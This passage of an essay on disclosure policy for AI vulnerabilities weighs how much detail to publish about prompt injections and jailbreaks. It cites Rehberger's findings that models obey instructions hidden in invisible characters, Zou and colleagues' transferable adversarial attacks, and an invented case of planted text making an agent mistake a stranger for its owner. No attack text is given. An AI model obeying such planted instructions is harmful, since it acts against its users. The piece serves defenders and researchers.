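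Attackers read the same announcements as defenders, so a faster patch doesn't necessarily make users safer. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) analysed 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Attackers had the advantage over defenders for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code came out before the patch. The institute's later *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that attacks began an average of 98 days earlier in such cases.

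Cyentia wrote both reports with Kenna Security, which sold software for managing vulnerabilities. Its figures may also exaggerate the effect of exploit code, since people are more likely to write it early for flaws that are easy to attack or already under attack. But its findings are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues, because telling the public that a flaw exists can lead the vendor to patch it sooner, even if releasing a working attack before the patch mainly helps criminals attack sooner.

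There seems to be no comparable study of AI flaws. Rehberger's dates are useful, but he chose which products to test and had no similar set of secret flaws for comparison. The evidence is also mixed. Anthropic and Amazon fixed their products after private notice, before he published anything. Google first heard in February 2024 that its models obey instructions hidden in invisible characters. Rehberger wrote publicly about the problem in August 2025 and reported in December that Google still hadn't addressed it in the models themselves.

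Results from the early 2000s also don't show what happens when no complete patch is possible. Publicity might then lead a developer to block only the published example and announce that the problem is fixed. This would shorten the measured repair time but leave users almost as exposed as before.

### How much detail to publish

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, argues that researchers should share successful prompt injections openly, as they do with information about malware. In the blogger's view, blocking one prompt gives users a false sense of security because another soon appears, and organisations won't understand the risk without vivid examples. The blogger would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can fix.

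That exception covers many of Rehberger's attacks, which started with a prompt injection but also needed a badly designed permission or an unguarded tool. Vendors fixed several of those flaws. The comparison with malware is also imperfect. Defenders often share a hash of a malicious file, which identifies the file without letting anyone run it. A hash of a prompt would be nearly useless because changing one word produces a different hash, so sharing prompts openly usually means sharing working attacks.

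Finders have several choices between silence and full release:

- *Describe the class of flaw.* The finder names the product and explains what kind of input causes what kind of harm. Users can take precautions, but other researchers have to take the result largely on trust.
- *Show redacted examples.* Readers can see the system fail, with the attack text or personal details removed. The finder should state how many attempts she made and how she chose the examples, or a few striking transcripts may give a misleading impression.
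- *Hold back some test cases.* The finder publishes a random half of her prompts and keeps the rest to check the repair. Suppose she has 40 and publishes 20. If none of the published prompts works after the repair but 9 of the secret ones do, the developer has probably blocked the wording and left the flaw. Secret cases also stay out of the training data of later models.
- *Release the full method.* Anyone can repeat the test, extend it and try it on other products. So can criminals.

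Replication is especially important in AI research because so many results depend on settings and chance. A researcher who can't see the prompts can't tell whether a reported success rate reflects the model or an unusual choice of tests. But replication doesn't require releasing the method to everyone at once. The finder can give the complete material to two or three people with no stake in the result, and publish their names and what they found. This is slower and requires readers to trust the checkers, but it is a reasonable tradeoff when the flaw is dangerous.

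Publishing a finding in full is easiest to defend when the flaw has been fixed, when many people could find the method themselves, or when misuse would do little damage. For example, a study of how AI systems flatter users can usually include every prompt. But a method that extracts dangerous biological information should stay private even after the developer has blocked it, because a small change might make it work again.

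### Models with released weights

A developer can't recall released weights, so an embargo on a jailbreak of an open model achieves little. That may be a reason to keep the jailbreak secret permanently, and Transluce makes an exception to its publication rules partly for such cases. But someone who controls a model's weights can often retrain it to stop refusing requests, so publishing a jailbreak may add little to what a determined person can already do.

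The danger to other people's systems can be greater. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that attacks developed on open models also worked, to varying degrees, on hosted ones, including ChatGPT. They told the affected companies before publishing their method and code. They argued that the technique was straightforward and that any dedicated team would eventually discover it. That is a fair defence of publishing the idea, but a weaker defence of releasing the code, which saves others the work of implementing the attack.

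Prompt injection also threatens businesses that have built agents on an open model. A finder can't notify every business that has downloaded the weights, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them. The warning should name the affected versions and suggest protections outside the model. The exact planted text can be published later.

Open models make it easier to check a method privately. A trusted colleague can run the same version on her own machine years later, without an account or any risk that the developer has changed it. Volunteers can therefore withhold a dangerous method from publication and still have someone verify it. This is much harder with a hosted model, which may soon be unavailable.

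### What the five volunteers could publish

When their 60-day limit expires, the five volunteers in the invented case should publish a short report, whether or not all four recipients have finished their repairs. It should name the affected models and framework, give the number of attempts and successes for each, and explain how to stop an agent from mistaking a stranger for its owner. If every recipient has a repair in place, the volunteers can release the planted text about 30 days later. Otherwise, they should withhold it for longer and explain why.

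Instead of the bystander's messages, the volunteers can publish a transcript of a private test that uses an invented family story, after removing the planted text from the transcript. During the embargo, an outside researcher should run the same test on all three models and record the results. The volunteers should also disclose that the original experiment exposed a real person's messages, but leave out the server's name, the date and the subject of the conversation.

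The hash posted on the first day matches only the exact text it was made from, so readers can't use a hash of the complete report to check a version with the method removed. The group should write a public report and a separate technical appendix, and post a hash of each. It can then prove the date of the public findings straight away and still keep the method private.
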